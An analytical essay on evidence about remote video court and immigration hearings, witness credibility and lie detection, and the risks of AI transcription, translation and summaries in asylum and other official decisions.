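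An earlier study by Frank Walsh and Edward Walsh (2008) found a much larger difference in the decisions themselves, with judges granting asylum nearly twice as often in person as by video. Their data came from before 2007, and in those years the courts did not record the format of most hearings. If staff were more likely to record it for some kinds of case than for others, the cases that Walsh and Walsh could classify may not have been typical. Eagly calls this a "fatal flaw". After 2007, the format is known for 97% of hearings.

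Detention can also bias studies of this kind. The courts used video almost exclusively for detainees, and only 7% of detainees applied for relief, compared with 49% of people who were never detained. A fair test has to compare detainees with other detainees, as Eagly's does. Her results also leave little room for an effect as large as the one Walsh and Walsh found. Even at the top of her confidence interval, a 39% success rate by video would correspond to about 52% in person, far less than double. Asylum is only one kind of relief, so video may matter more in asylum cases.

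### Why people might not apply

To find out why video might discourage people, Eagly visited courts and detention centres in six areas and conducted 49 interviews, mostly with lawyers but also with judges and others. The immigration authorities restrict researchers' access to detainees, and she interviewed none. Her account of what detainees thought therefore relies on what other people told her or what she inferred from watching them.

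Many people appearing by video did not seem to follow what was happening. Some video rooms looked like broom closets with a television, and in others people in prison jumpsuits sat on plastic chairs under guard. The screen sometimes showed only the interpreter's face or the back of the judge's computer, so people could not tell who was speaking or whether a question was meant for them. One man pressed his ear against the television to hear. Judges often explained rights, including the right to apply for relief, to a whole group at once, and a person who missed the explanation might never learn that they could apply.

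Lawyers told Eagly that detainees also thought video hearings were unfair. Someone who expects to lose has little reason to stay locked up longer to fight, and applying for relief meant staying longer. Video cases lasted 112 days on average with an application and 8 without one. The time in detention cannot by itself explain why fewer people applied by video, because in-person cases lasted even longer, at 150 days with an application and 11 without.

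Practical obstacles may matter as much as discouragement. A detainee in a courtroom can hand an application to the judge and a copy to the prosecutor. Over video, a detainee without a lawyer has to post it in advance through the detention centre's mail, and a judge can treat it as late if it arrives after the deadline, even if the detainee sent it on time. One man was given the wrong address, and his application was returned to him after the deadline.

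Video made it harder for some lawyers to represent detainees, although court officials had expected it to help detainees find lawyers. The officials reasoned that lawyers could appear at a courtroom near their offices instead of travelling to a remote one. But when a detainee came to court, the lawyer could get a signature, explain the next step or calm the client down on the same visit. With video, each of these could take a separate trip to the detention centre, and one lawyer described a two-hour drive. Most lawyers in these courts worked alone or in small firms, often for a low fixed fee, so some could not afford to take video cases.

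Court records provide some evidence that people defend themselves less over video. Among people who received extra time to look for a lawyer, 36% of those appearing in person found one, compared with 29% of those on video.

Detainees at the courthouse could also watch other people's cases. One judge recalled that detainees used to see which lawyers were good and sometimes left with a business card. Prosecutors and lawyers discussed bond amounts and possible outcomes before the judge came in, and people on video missed most of that. Their relatives, who might have helped find a lawyer or collect evidence, had to sit in the courtroom, where the screen usually faced the judge.

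The study cannot tell us how much each of these contributed.

### The screen or the detention centre?

Judges did not send weak cases to video, which makes it less likely that the people on video simply had fewer claims to make. The format depended mainly on where the detention centre was and whether the courtroom had the equipment, and it seldom changed once a case had begun. Since 1996 the courts have not needed the detainee's consent to use video, and judges moved a detained case from video to an in-person hearing only about 100 times a year. Each court assigned cases to its judges at random. In the eight-court sample, 61% of the judges heard cases both ways, so much of the comparison is between people who appeared before the same judge.

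The weak point of Eagly's model is that it does not control for the detention centre. The immigration authorities decide where to hold people, and sometimes move them because another centre has free beds. A person held far from the city is more likely to appear by video, and is also further from lawyers, relatives and charities. Part of the apparent effect of video may therefore be due to distance.

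The centres may also have held different kinds of people. Some forms of relief are open only to those who have lived in the United States for years, and the model doesn't account for length of residence. If remote centres held more people who had just crossed the border, fewer people there would have had any relief to apply for. The controls for charge and region of origin remove some of this difference but probably not all of it.

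Eligibility could explain the whole result only if people with a claim worth making were almost twice as common in the in-person group, even after matching on judge, charge, region and legal representation. A difference that large is unlikely, though possible when one centre mainly receives people from the border and another receives long-settled residents. Selection probably explains some of the gap but not all of it. Detainees who were held at a distance and heard by video almost certainly defended themselves less, but it is uncertain how much of this was due to video alone.

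Comparing applications from the same detention centres before and after they switched to video would give stronger evidence of whether video itself reduces them. The distance would stay constant, and a sudden fall in applications would be hard to attribute to a different mix of people. Several courts were making that switch during these years, but Eagly's article does not include such a comparison.

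### When video makes it easier to take part

Remote hearings can make it easier to attend, but detainees, like Chicago's bail defendants, have little chance to miss a hearing anyway. Among about 167,000 cases, Eagly found only 765 in which a detainee had been ordered deported after missing a hearing, and she excluded these from her sample.

The situation is different for people who are not detained, because a judge can order them deported if they miss a hearing, before they have said anything. For someone who lives hundreds of miles from the court, video may be the only realistic way to be heard.

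The newest figures on remote immigration hearings are in *Immigration Courts* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The immigration courts held nearly 6 million hearings in fiscal years 2022 to 2025, 37% of them remotely. Most of the remote hearings took place on WebEx, an internet video service that people can use from home or a lawyer's office.

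Detained people gain less than others from avoiding a journey, yet they are more likely to appear remotely. About 73% of their hearings were remote (531,000 out of 731,000), compared with about a third for everyone else. The split is approximate because GAO used each person's custody status on the date the data were extracted, not on the day of the hearing.

The judges, government lawyers and private lawyers whom GAO interviewed mostly spoke favourably of video hearings. The immigration court at Fort Snelling covers Minnesota, North Dakota and South Dakota, where distance and winter weather can keep people from attending in person. GAO staff watched a person in Alaska attend a hearing at the court in Tacoma, Washington, over WebEx and learn that the case belonged with another judge. Attending by video had saved that person a flight. Witnesses abroad can now answer questions live by video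 instead of sending a written statement.

Lawyers can also represent people in places that have few immigration lawyers. Eagly found that people on video were less likely to have a lawyer, but the lawyers she interviewed still had to go to a courtroom for the hearing and to a detention centre to see the client. With WebEx, a lawyer may not have to travel to court and can talk by telephone to a client who isn't detained, though clients in detention are still hard to reach.

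The equipment has also improved. GAO staff observed 22 hearings and saw no technical problems in 15 and only minor ones in the other seven. Eagly's interviewees had described frozen pictures, black screens and long delays. If those problems discouraged people from defending themselves, the effect should be smaller today.

Interpretation remains a serious problem. About 5.7 million of the hearings were for people who did not speak English. In a courtroom, an interpreter can speak into the person's headphones while the hearing continues. WebEx cannot do this while making the recording that the courts require, so everyone has to pause after each statement for the interpreter. Officials and others told GAO that this can double or triple the length of a hearing.

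A practice that a judge finds efficient may also work badly for the people in the hearing. One judge told GAO that WebEx let her group people by language and explain their rights to each group once through an interpreter, which saves time. But a lawyer Eagly interviewed called group explanations over video a disaster for people without lawyers, because nobody checks whether each person has understood.

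GAO's interviews are good evidence that remote hearings suit the professionals who work in these courts, and they identify plausible benefits for people who would otherwise have to travel. But GAO did not interview anyone facing deportation or compare the outcomes of remote and in-person cases, so its interviews cannot show whether detainees on video still apply less often. A new study could test this with the courts' own records, but it would also need data on whether the lawyer was in the room, because the recorded format covers only the judge and the person facing deportation.

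## Does a screen or a machine-made record change who is believed?

A detainee who does apply to stay in the country still has to be believed, often with little evidence to support his account. Video could make him seem less credible, and it could also make it harder for the judge to tell whether he is lying. Either effect can occur without the other. In most of the experiments that measured both, people on a screen made a somewhat worse impression, but observers were no worse at detecting lies.

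Much of the argument concerns demeanour, meaning how a person looks and sounds when speaking. A screen hides some of it, a written transcript hides nearly all of it, and an AI-written summary also leaves out much of what the person said.

### Children in court and on closed-circuit television

Many of the early experiments involved children, because courts wanted to spare them from facing the accused. In *Face-to-Face Confrontation* (Goodman, Tobey and colleagues, 1998), children aged five to six and eight to nine each played with a man they did not know. About two weeks later, they testified about it in a city courtroom. Members of the public, acting as jurors, watched the child either in open court or on closed-circuit television (CCTV), then deliberated to reach a verdict.

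The Scottish Government's review *Pre-recorded evidence and juror decision-making* describes research with 1,201 mock jurors. They found children less credible on CCTV than in open court, although they also thought the children on CCTV were less distressed and more consistent. They were no better at telling accurate testimony from inaccurate testimony in one setting than in the other. Younger children were less suggestible when they testified from another room, and children who testified in open court were more anxious beforehand.

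Orcutt and colleagues (2001) tested whether mock jurors were better at detecting children's lies in court than over CCTV. According to the Scottish Government review, 70 children aged seven to nine made a video with a man. Some showed the camera their bare arms, toes and belly buttons, and others showed only their sleeves, shoes and belt buckles. Three weeks later the children testified in court or by CCTV, and the researchers had told some of them to lie. The 987 mock jurors were no better at detecting lies when the child was in the courtroom, but they rated children on CCTV as less accurate, less intelligent, less honest and more likely to have made the story up. Before deliberating, they were also less inclined to convict in the CCTV trials, but that difference was no longer significant after up to 30 minutes of discussion.

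The same thing happened in a 2006 experiment by Goodman and colleagues with 370 mock jurors and recorded testimony. The recording made the child less credible to jurors and reduced their sympathy, but it had no significant effect by the end of deliberation. Timing may matter even without a discussion. When Ross and colleagues (1994) asked 300 students for a verdict at the end of a filmed trial, the way the child testified made no difference. Another 300 students, asked immediately after the child's testimony, convicted more often if the child had testified in open court.

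These results are reassuring for jury trials, but less so than they look. Orcutt's 987 jurors formed about 82 juries. If half of the juries saw each format, conviction rates would have had to differ by roughly 20 percentage points to reach statistical significance, so the study could easily have missed a smaller but still serious effect. The Scottish review also probably counts one experiment twice. It treats a 1995 report by Tobey and colleagues as a separate experiment from the 1998 article, but both have the same number of jurors, and everyone who wrote the report also worked on the article.

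Evidence from real trials is similar. Davies and colleagues observed 93 trials with child witnesses in England and Wales and found no significant difference in guilty verdicts between live and recorded testimony. But a judge who sets bail or decides an immigration case usually sits alone, without the discussion that can correct a juror's first impression.

### Live witnesses and witnesses on video

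The psychologist Sara Landström tested adults as well as children. Her doctoral thesis, *CCTV, Live and Videotapes* (2008), reports four experiments in which mock jurors watched witnesses lie or tell the truth.

| Witnesses | Mock jurors | What varied | Who made the better impression | Lies and truths judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 122 | Live or video | Live witnesses | 49.2% live, 50.8% video |
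| Children | 136 | Live or video | Live witnesses | 59.6% overall |
| Children | 240 | Live, two-way CCTV or recorded video | Live witnesses, then CCTV, then recorded video | 58.3% overall |
| Children | 256 | Four camera shots | Children in a long shot | About 50% |

The experiment with adults separates the two effects most clearly. People who saw the witnesses live thought they were more honest than people who watched on video did, yet neither group could tell who was lying. The live observers also wrongly believed that they remembered the statements better. In the first experiment with children, the live observers believed the same and did remember more. That experiment, reported in *Children's Live and Videotaped Testimonies* (Landström, Granhag and Hartwig, 2007), used only 14 children, so one or two unusually poor liars could have pushed accuracy above 50%.

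Some researchers have found no loss of credibility. In *Does Convenience Come with a Price*, 275 online participants judged a forensic psychologist's testimony much the same whether it was given in court, by videoconference or by telephone. Experts may lose less credibility than other witnesses when they testify remotely, since theirs depends partly on their qualifications. But the participants watched the whole scene as a film, so even the witness "in court" was on their screens. Several of the older experiments on children have the same problem, as does a recent jury experiment described in the ABA Journal's *Jurors are as attentive, engaged during online proceedings as those in courtroom*. Its 317 participants were about equally attentive whether they sat together or met online, but all saw a recorded trial.

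Reviewers also differ in their conclusions. *Remote Testimonial Fact Finding*, a literature review, reports that the most credible studies of comparable situations suggest video has little or no effect on people's decisions. This fits the findings on verdicts better than those on witness ratings. Video can affect ratings without affecting verdicts, as in the experiment *The effect of initial meeting context and video mediation on jury*, where participants viewed an eyewitness more negatively on video but were no less willing to convict. In *Seeing is believing*, Given-Wilson and Memon (2022) searched systematically for research on the credibility of people appearing live or remotely in legal settings and found only nine papers that qualified.

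The evidence supports a modest loss of credibility for ordinary witnesses on video, especially children, but does not explain it. One possibility is that people overestimate how much a live link calms a child. McAuliff and Kovera (2012) surveyed 261 people eligible for jury service, who expected a child to be more confident and less fidgety on a live link than in court. Researchers who watched real trials found no reliable difference of this kind. Jurors may therefore find a child on video less credible if she is still nervous.

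### Bad sound, camera angles and backgrounds

Some of the harm may come from poor equipment. *Sound and Credibility in the Virtual Court* (Bild, Redman and colleagues, 2021) tested this in three online experiments with 593 participants, who heard the same testimony with clear sound or with an echo, as if the witness were in a large room.

In the first experiment, each participant heard two boys, one describing a visit to the doctor and the other a trip to the cinema. One recording was clear and the other had the echo. On a five-point scale of credibility, reliability and trustworthiness, the boy on the clear recording averaged 4.07 and the boy on the echoing one 3.72. In the second experiment, which tested memory, participants correctly recognised 72% of true details from the clear testimony and 66% from the echoing testimony. They also accepted more false details after the echoing testimony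 (38%) than after the clear testimony (32%).

The third experiment is closest to a trial. Participants read about a driver who had hit a child outside a school and rated the driver's guilt. They then heard a prosecution witness and a defence witness disagree about how far away the car was when the child ran out. One witness's audio had the echo. Participants trusted the clear witness more and shifted their guilt ratings in that witness's favour. Most of the shift came from participants who heard the defence clearly and became less convinced of the driver's guilt.

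Bild and colleagues explain this by fluency, which is how easy something feels to process. People notice that listening is hard work but blame the speaker or the story instead of the microphone. The researchers included guilt ratings only from the 118 of 205 participants who could repeat both distances correctly. These participants' judgements changed even though they had understood the main point.

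The echo made the child much harder to understand. In the first experiment, participants rated the bad recording 2.0 out of 5 for ease of understanding, compared with 4.1 for the good one. The results therefore apply more to a very bad line than to an occasional crackle. Participants also didn't deliberate or try to detect lies.

Telling people to ignore poor picture or sound may not help. *Audiovisual quality impacts assessments of job candidates in video interviews* reports two experiments on simulated job interviews in which viewers preferred candidates with good picture and sound, even after an explicit warning not to let quality influence them. A judge may sincerely believe that she made allowances for a bad connection and still have found the witness less credible because of it.

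Camera framing also influences impressions. The psychologist Daniel Lassiter and his colleagues found that viewers considered a filmed confession more voluntary when the camera showed only the suspect than when it showed the suspect and the interrogator equally. The usual explanation is that people attribute events to whoever is most visible, so they underestimate the pressure from an officer they cannot see. In Landström's fourth experiment, children filmed in close-up seemed to be thinking harder, while those filmed in a long shot made a better impression. Many video hearings show the defendant in a tight frame, perhaps without anyone in court having chosen it.

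A person's background on video also affects how others judge them. Muir, Newman and Rossner (2024) showed people defendants in front of different backgrounds and found that those in custodial settings came across less favourably than those at home or in front of a neutral background. This is a particular problem for custody links, because prisoners can't choose their background. Defendants who appeared as a still image also did worse than those on moving video. Witnesses rarely used to give evidence from home, where the room itself can shape people's views of their personality, as the review *The role of video background cues in the virtual court* (2023) explains.

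Courts can restore some of the credibility that people lose on video. The Advocate, a Canadian legal magazine, describes one study in which remote participants seemed more credible on a larger screen. In another, a system reproduced realistic sound, eye contact and body size, and people rated the accused about as honest and trustworthy as when he appeared in person. If that result holds up, much of the loss comes from how courts usually set up video, and a better setup would prevent that part of it.

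### How well can anyone detect a lie?

Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) combined 206 studies and found that people were right about 54% of the time when they judged whether someone was lying, compared with 50% expected by chance, according to Wilkman (2022), in *Finnish District Judges' Assessments of Live Versus Video-Mediated Party Statements in Court*. The psychologist Timothy Levine has argued that the extra four points come from a few people who lie very badly. People often object to video because the judge cannot see the witness properly, but that matters less for accuracy if a proper view is of little use.

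Judges and police officers are more confident than other people at detecting lies, but no more accurate. They seldom find out whether they were right, so they can't learn from their mistakes. The most common sign people look for is an averted gaze, which doesn't reliably indicate lying. A video link can make people seem to be looking away when they aren't, as in Chicago's bail court. Honest witnesses can also be as nervous as liars.

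Wilkman surveyed 47 Finnish district judges, who said they gave the same weight to statements in person and by video. Even so, they thought it was easier to detect lies in person, and those who believed most in body language felt this most strongly. Finland's Supreme Court had ruled in 2013 that judges cannot assess a statement's reliability from facial expressions, gestures or emotional reactions. It told them to look at the content instead, including its coherence, detail and consistency over time. Only some of this advice has good support. Truthful accounts tend to contain more detail, but liars can be coherent, and they may stick to their story more closely than honest people, who are trying to remember what happened.

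If observers get 54 out of 100 judgements right with the whole person in front of them, removing demeanour entirely should cost about four correct judgements in a hundred. It should probably cost fewer, because some of the 54 come from what people said. But a screen can still do harm when accuracy stays the same. Suppose 50 witnesses are truthful and 50 are lying, and video makes all of them seem a little less honest:

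| | In person | By video |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful witnesses believed | 30 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Liars disbelieved | 24 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| Correct judgements | 54 of 100 | 54 of 100 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern matches what Landström found with adults. With video, the judge is right just as often but disbelieves five more honest people. An experimenter who measured only accuracy would report that video made no difference.

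In most experiments about half of the witnesses lie, but real witnesses may be more honest. If 90 out of 100 were truthful and the judge believed the same proportions of truthful and lying witnesses as in the table, a general loss of trust would also make the judge less accurate, with correct judgements falling from about 59 in person to 51 by video.

Lies in laboratory studies are usually short, low in stakes and not tested by cross-examination, so a judge in a long trial may do better than 54%. That advantage would come mainly from documents, other witnesses and good questions, which are all available over video as long as everyone can see the documents and hear the questions.

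### Does presence do anything else?

Defenders of in-person hearings can accept all this and still object to video, arguing that people are less willing to lie in person. In *Coy v. Iowa* (1988), the US Supreme Court reasoned that it is harder to lie about someone to their face than behind their back. Two years later, in *Maryland v. Craig*, it nevertheless allowed children to testify by CCTV when facing the accused would seriously distress them.

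The experiments above can't settle whether the Court was right about lying, because the researchers decided who would lie. They measured how well observers caught liars, but not how many people would tell the truth in court and lie on a screen. Young children, however, were less suggestible when they testified by CCTV, which suggests that presence may make it harder for a frightened witness to give an accurate account. Presence may still deter an adult who is considering a lie, but a good test of that would have to let people choose whether to lie.

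Remote testimony creates another risk, because the court doesn't know who else is in the room with the witness. In 2021 a defendant in Michigan threatened the victim during a remote hearing while hiding in the same room as the victim and pretending to be elsewhere, according to *Procedural safeguards in remote criminal hearings*. Judges can ask whether anyone is with the witness, have the camera show the room, or require the witness to testify from a place where a court officer is present. These measures protect against coaching and threats better than watching the witness's face closely on a screen would.

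Another argument for hearing people in person is that it is more humane. Someone in the room is harder to treat as a file, and a judge may notice that a person is confused, ill or frightened without drawing any conclusion about honesty. If demeanour is poor evidence of lying, its defenders have to rely on other uses such as these. In *Virtual Trials*, Bandes and Feigenson (2020) examine demeanour together with the courtroom as a place and the presence of the public, and ask which parts of the tradition courts can still justify "after the myths are pared away".

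*Empathy and Remote Legal Proceedings*, by the same two scholars, reviews whether judges feel less empathy for people on video. The idea is plausible, but the studies of bail and immigration hearings that some people take as support for it are weak evidence, because unprepared lawyers and fewer applications could explain much of what they found. The argument from humanity is stronger as a claim about how courts should treat people. On that view, a judge owes a person attention even if it never changes the result.

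### From speech to text

A transcript gives the reader almost nothing about the speaker except their words, which can be fairer. Bild and colleagues cite research in which people found eyewitnesses with foreign accents less credible, and a reader doesn't hear an accent. But if software makes the transcript, the accent may cause errors in the text.

Engineers usually measure these errors with the word error rate. They count the words that the system replaced (S), left out (D) or added (I), and divide by the number of words the person really said (N):

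word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

If a witness says "I did not see him" and the transcript reads "I did see him", the system has missed one word out of five, an error rate of 20%. Dropping an "um" would add just as much to the error rate. A transcript with a low error rate can therefore still change the meaning of the testimony, and a court would also need to know which words were wrong.

Average error rates also hide differences between speakers. Koenecke and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from five large American companies and found an average error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Newer systems are considerably more accurate, so these figures don't describe what a court would buy today. A court should still ask for results by accent and dialect instead of a single average.

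Speech recognition can also add words. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found that about 1% of transcripts made with OpenAI's Whisper contained whole phrases that nobody had said. These were more common when speakers paused for longer. A hesitant witness's transcript is therefore more likely to contain invented phrases, and nothing on the page distinguishes them from what she said.

Translation adds another step at which meaning can change. Human interpreters make mistakes too, but they can stop and ask what the speaker meant. A translation system normally produces a fluent sentence even when the original was unclear, so an English-speaking official sees no sign of uncertainty.

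In an invented asylum interview, an Iranian man says in Persian that men came to his house looking for him. When the official asks when this happened, he says, "A week after new year," stops for several seconds, and adds, "No, perhaps two weeks." The Iranian new year falls around 21 March, so he means late March or early April. Translation software translates his words correctly but capitalises "New Year" and leaves out the pause. Another system then summarises the interview as "Men came to the applicant's home in early January."

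The man had written "end of March" on an earlier form. The summary leaves the official with two dates almost three months apart, both stated as certain, although on the recording he was unsure only about a week. An official who treats consistency as a sign of truth will see a contradiction and believe him less.

### AI summaries in asylum cases

The British Home Office has tested a tool that does the last of these steps. It uses a language model to summarise transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), officials with the summaries took an average of 23 minutes (32%) less to review a transcript than a comparison group. A separate tool, which searches for information about conditions in applicants' countries, saved 37 minutes per case.

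Technical specialists read every summary before officials could use it and removed 9% for being inaccurate or incomplete. The evaluation doesn't report what the errors were, how serious they were or whether they were more common for some nationalities.

The Home Office then checked a sample of the decisions and found that their quality was similar with and without the tool. This finding covers only summaries that had already passed inspection. If officials used the tool without that inspection and the error rate stayed the same, 90 of every 1,000 applicants would have a faulty summary in their file. The official could catch the error by reading the transcript, but much of the time saved presumably comes from reading less of the transcript.

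The summaries didn't show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left these references out to keep the pilot simple, and some officials said they saved less time as a result. References would also make errors easier to catch. In the invented case, a link from "early January" to the man's own words would let the official find the mistake in seconds.

Officials' opinions of the tool were mixed. Only 26 answered the survey. Of these, 77% said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought they contained the right amount of information, and 23% (about six officials) were not fully confident in them. In 11 interviews, nobody thought a summary had influenced their decisions. That is weak evidence, because the experiments with bad sound and warnings suggest that people are poor at noticing what influences them.

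The government's main reassurance is that a person still decides. In *Asylum* (April 2026), a written answer to Parliament, the minister Alex Norris repeated that officials cannot use the tool to decide a claim. Critics are more concerned about what the official reads. According to a legal opinion reported by the immigration law site EIN, the tools "create new text" instead of organising what the applicant said. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns of further inaccuracy when a model summarises interviews with people whose first language is not English. The evaluation gives no error rates by language, so it neither confirms nor rules this out.

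A summary could also make some applicants seem more credible. It removes the stumbling, repetition and bad sound that make listeners distrust a speaker, and Bild's results suggest that a smoother account should seem more believable. None of the experiments here compares how much officials believe the same person when they hear the testimony live, read a transcript or read an AI summary. An agency could run such a test cheaply on old cases before relying on summaries in new ones.

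### Can a machine score truthfulness?

People detect lies badly, and developers have tried to do better with software that analyses faces, voices and words. In the iBorderCtrl project, which the European Union funded from 2016 to 2019, an animated border guard questioned travellers on a screen while software analysed their faces for signs of deceit. But decades of research have found no expression or gesture that reliably shows that someone is lying, so a camera that records tiny movements more precisely than a judge can see them may only be a better measure of nervousness.

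Words are a more promising source. Psychologists have developed a checklist of 19 features, called criteria-based content analysis, to assess whether a statement comes from real memory. The features include superfluous details and spontaneous corrections. Methods like this do better than chance, but Wilkman concludes that they need more work before criminal courts can use them. A system that applied them to an AI summary would be even less reliable. The Iranian man's "No, perhaps two weeks" is a spontaneous correction, which counts in his favour on the checklist, but the summary removed it.

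Even a much better lie detector would wrongly flag many honest people. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time about both liars and truthful witnesses, far above the human average, and 100 out of 1,000 witnesses lie. It would flag 80 of the liars and 180 of the 900 truthful witnesses, so 69% of the flagged witnesses would be telling the truth. An official who treated a flag as strong evidence of lying would be wrong about most of them.

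Developers would also need examples of real testimony with reliable labels for who lied, and courts rarely have them. A confession or document sometimes shows who lied, but those cases may differ from those where judges most want help. Lies told on instruction in a laboratory are easier to collect, but the people telling them have little to lose. If developers used verdicts as labels instead, the software would learn to predict whom courts had believed and would copy any tendency to distrust witnesses with bad microphones.

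## How much can findings about video tell us about AI?

Almost none of the evidence on video hearings involves a machine that decides anything. Applying it to AI takes an argument with three premises:

1. Video changed outcomes in some courts, although officials presented it as a neutral channel.
2. It did so through mechanisms that researchers can identify.
3. Some of these mechanisms also operate when AI enters a procedure.

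If all three are true, courts and agencies should expect similar effects from AI and test for them.

Officials presented video as neutral. In 2005 an assistant chief immigration judge described video and in-person hearings as "functionally equivalent", according to Eagly, and the immigration courts claimed in a fact sheet that video did not change outcomes. That was nearly right about judges, who granted applications at similar rates, but it left out the people who never applied. Diamond and colleagues found that nobody in Chicago researched the likely effects before the cameras were installed or while they were new. Judges also relied on guesswork instead of data. One federal court ruled out sentencing by video because a videotape is "still a picture, not a life", while another thought it could observe a defendant just as well on a screen.

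Video did not change outcomes everywhere. Pleas in the Crown Court, for example, hardly changed. The comparison with AI therefore relies only on the premise that a supposedly neutral channel can change outcomes. That is enough reason to test the similar claim that advisory AI is harmless because a person still decides.

The claim about mechanisms is weaker. Experiments have isolated a few mechanisms, such as bad sound, but in real courts several operated at once. Diamond and colleagues could not tell which ones raised bail, and Eagly could not tell how much each possible cause contributed to the fall in applications. Each mechanism needs its own argument for how far it applies to AI.

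### Loss or distortion of information

A judge and a risk score work from different information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, write their predictions as:

machine's prediction = f(X)

judge's prediction = g(X, U, ε)

X is recorded information, such as age, charges and earlier convictions. U is relevant information that a judge can notice but nobody has recorded, such as remorse. ε is noise, meaning cues that carry little or no information, such as demeanour or the judge's own tiredness. The machine uses the function f, and the judge uses g, to turn their inputs into a prediction.

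In the same scheme, a poor video link hides part of U and adds to ε, as when an echo made honest-sounding witnesses seem less credible. An AI system that reads only the file loses all of U, but demeanour no longer adds to ε. Whether the prediction improves depends on how much of what the judge saw was useful, and very little of it was useful for detecting lies.

Parole is a harder case. In 2026 Büschken, Donnelly and colleagues used GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, to analyse transcripts of parole hearings. They describe the purpose of these hearings as comparing the person who committed the crime with the person now in front of the board. The model received only the words. If a candidate's voice breaks when he talks about the victim, the transcript leaves that out, whether it is part of U or perhaps of ε.

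AI can also put errors into X itself. If a summary changes late March to "early January," the formula or the official will treat the wrong date like any other fact. Video seldom introduces such errors, because the judge can usually tell when the sound is bad.

Losing information can make decisions fairer. Mentovich and Rabinovich-Einy describe American traffic cases that courts moved from the courtroom to written exchanges online. Fines and charge reductions had differed by race and age in the courtroom, but those gaps disappeared in the written cases.

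An agency could check for harmful loss using old cases that were recorded. It would randomly assign some officials to use the machine-made record and others to use a careful record made by people. If both groups reached the same decisions in a large enough sample, including for applicants who needed an interpreter, the machine-made record would have lost nothing that mattered.

### Distance between the decider and the person

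A video call can do harm even when no information is lost. For *Video call glitches trigger uncanniness and harm consequential life outcomes* (2025), Melanie Brucks, Jacqueline Rifkin and Jeff Johnson inserted glitches of less than a second into natural pauses in speech, so viewers missed no words. In a simulated medical consultation with 497 participants, 77% were confident in the health professional after a smooth call and 61% after a disrupted one, according to Scimex's *Video call glitches could have life-altering consequences*. The researchers argue that a glitch breaks the illusion of face-to-face contact and makes the other person seem eerie. In line with this, they found that glitches did no damage when viewers were looking at slides instead of a face, as reported in Columbia Business School's *Video call glitches can cost you job or your freedom*.

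The researchers also searched the transcripts of 472 online parole hearings for mentions of glitches. Boards granted parole in 60% of the hearings without a glitch and 48% of those with one. The candidates all used the same institutional internet, so glitches should have been close to random. But the search found only glitches that someone mentioned, and people are more likely to mention the ones that drown out words. Longer hearings also leave more time for something to go wrong, and they may differ from short ones in other ways. The parole figures are alarming, but unlike the experiments, they can't separate the effect of eeriness from the effect of lost information.

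A transcript doesn't show the person's face, so a model that reads one wouldn't react like this on its own, but it could copy the reaction from past decisions. A model trained to predict parole decisions, for example, might learn that remarks such as "you froze" go with refusals, and then be more likely to predict refusal for the next candidate whose connection failed. Developers can check for this by deleting the remarks and seeing whether the prediction changes.

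Distance may matter more for the official who signs the decision. One immigration judge told Eagly that video was dehumanising because it was like television, which you turn off when the show is over. An official who sees only a score and a draft is even further from the person. But there is little evidence that such distance makes decisions harsher. Immigration judges granted similar shares of applications in video and in-person hearings, and Diamond and colleagues mention that video might help some defendants by making them look less dangerous.

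To test whether distance affects decisions, an agency could give officials the same AI draft and have half of them also watch a recording of the interview while the others read an accurate transcript. If both groups made the same decisions, that would suggest distance has no effect. A difference would be harder to interpret, because a recording also conveys tone of voice.

### Reduced participation

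Detained immigrants were less likely to apply for permission to stay when they appeared by video, and fewer defendants in London's virtual courts had a lawyer. An AI system could have a similar effect if claimants have to deal with it instead of a person. A chatbot might ask a claimant ten questions and never reach the fact her claim depends on. She might also give up, or accept a wrong summary of her case because she doesn't realise she can correct it.

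Participation can collapse even in systems that involve neither a video link nor a judge. In the late 2000s, Indiana hired IBM to run its welfare administration, and websites and call centres replaced much of the help people used to get from local caseworkers. The state stopped the project after two years, when it had reached 59 of 92 counties, according to a summary from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute.

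Because the counties switched at different times, Wu and Meyer's *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* could compare those that had switched with those that had not, using records covering nearly three million people. One year after a county switched, enrolment had fallen by 15% in food assistance, 24% in cash aid for poor families and 4% in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

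A fall in enrolment is not always a failure, since some of the people excluded may not have needed the help. Wu and Meyer found that the system mostly kept out the less needy among new applicants, but mostly removed the needier among people already receiving benefits, who had to prove again that they qualified. An average across both groups would have hidden this difference. Much of the fall in Medicaid enrolment persisted after the state scrapped the system.

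Indiana's system was ordinary automation, not AI in the current sense. It also came with a stricter policy on mistakes in forms, which the Becker Friedman Institute names as a likely cause, along with too little personal help and overwhelmed call centres. A language model might remove some of these obstacles by answering at once in the claimant's own language and pointing out missing documents.

Technology has already increased participation in some courts. Mentovich and Rabinovich Einy describe an American online platform for people with outstanding warrants, many of whom avoid court because they are afraid to appear in person. Other people never contest a wrong traffic ticket because they can't take time off work. Without a website, these people often had no contact with the court at all, whereas Indiana's claimants previously had a caseworker. Whether AI raises or lowers participation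 will probably depend on what it replaces.

To show that participation has not fallen, an agency has to count the people who could have made a claim as well as those who did. It should introduce the system in some offices before others. If people in both groups of offices continue to apply, find lawyers, send evidence and object at the same rates, the system is not reducing participation. The agency should also check the poorest claimants separately, because the average was misleading in Indiana.

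### Pressure for speed and volume

Courts often adopt video to get through more cases. US immigration officials called it a "force multiplier". In San Antonio, where Eagly watched hearings, judges told detainees that headquarters required them to finish all detained cases in 60 days, though the formal goal was 85%. Chicago centralised its bail hearings partly for efficiency, then added cameras to speed them up.

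The pressure in Chicago therefore came before the cameras. It may have led the county to adopt video and also led judges to spend 30 seconds on each case. If so, the pressure could explain the rise in bail without video, although video could also have raised bail through that pressure. Bail might not rise in a court that gave every video case 20 minutes.

Agencies buy AI for much the same reason. In the Home Office's asylum pilot, AI summaries cut the time for reviewing an interview transcript by about a third. Officials could use the time saved to check the summary against the transcript. But if their managers raised the daily target by nearly half, officials would lose that time and have to trust the summary.

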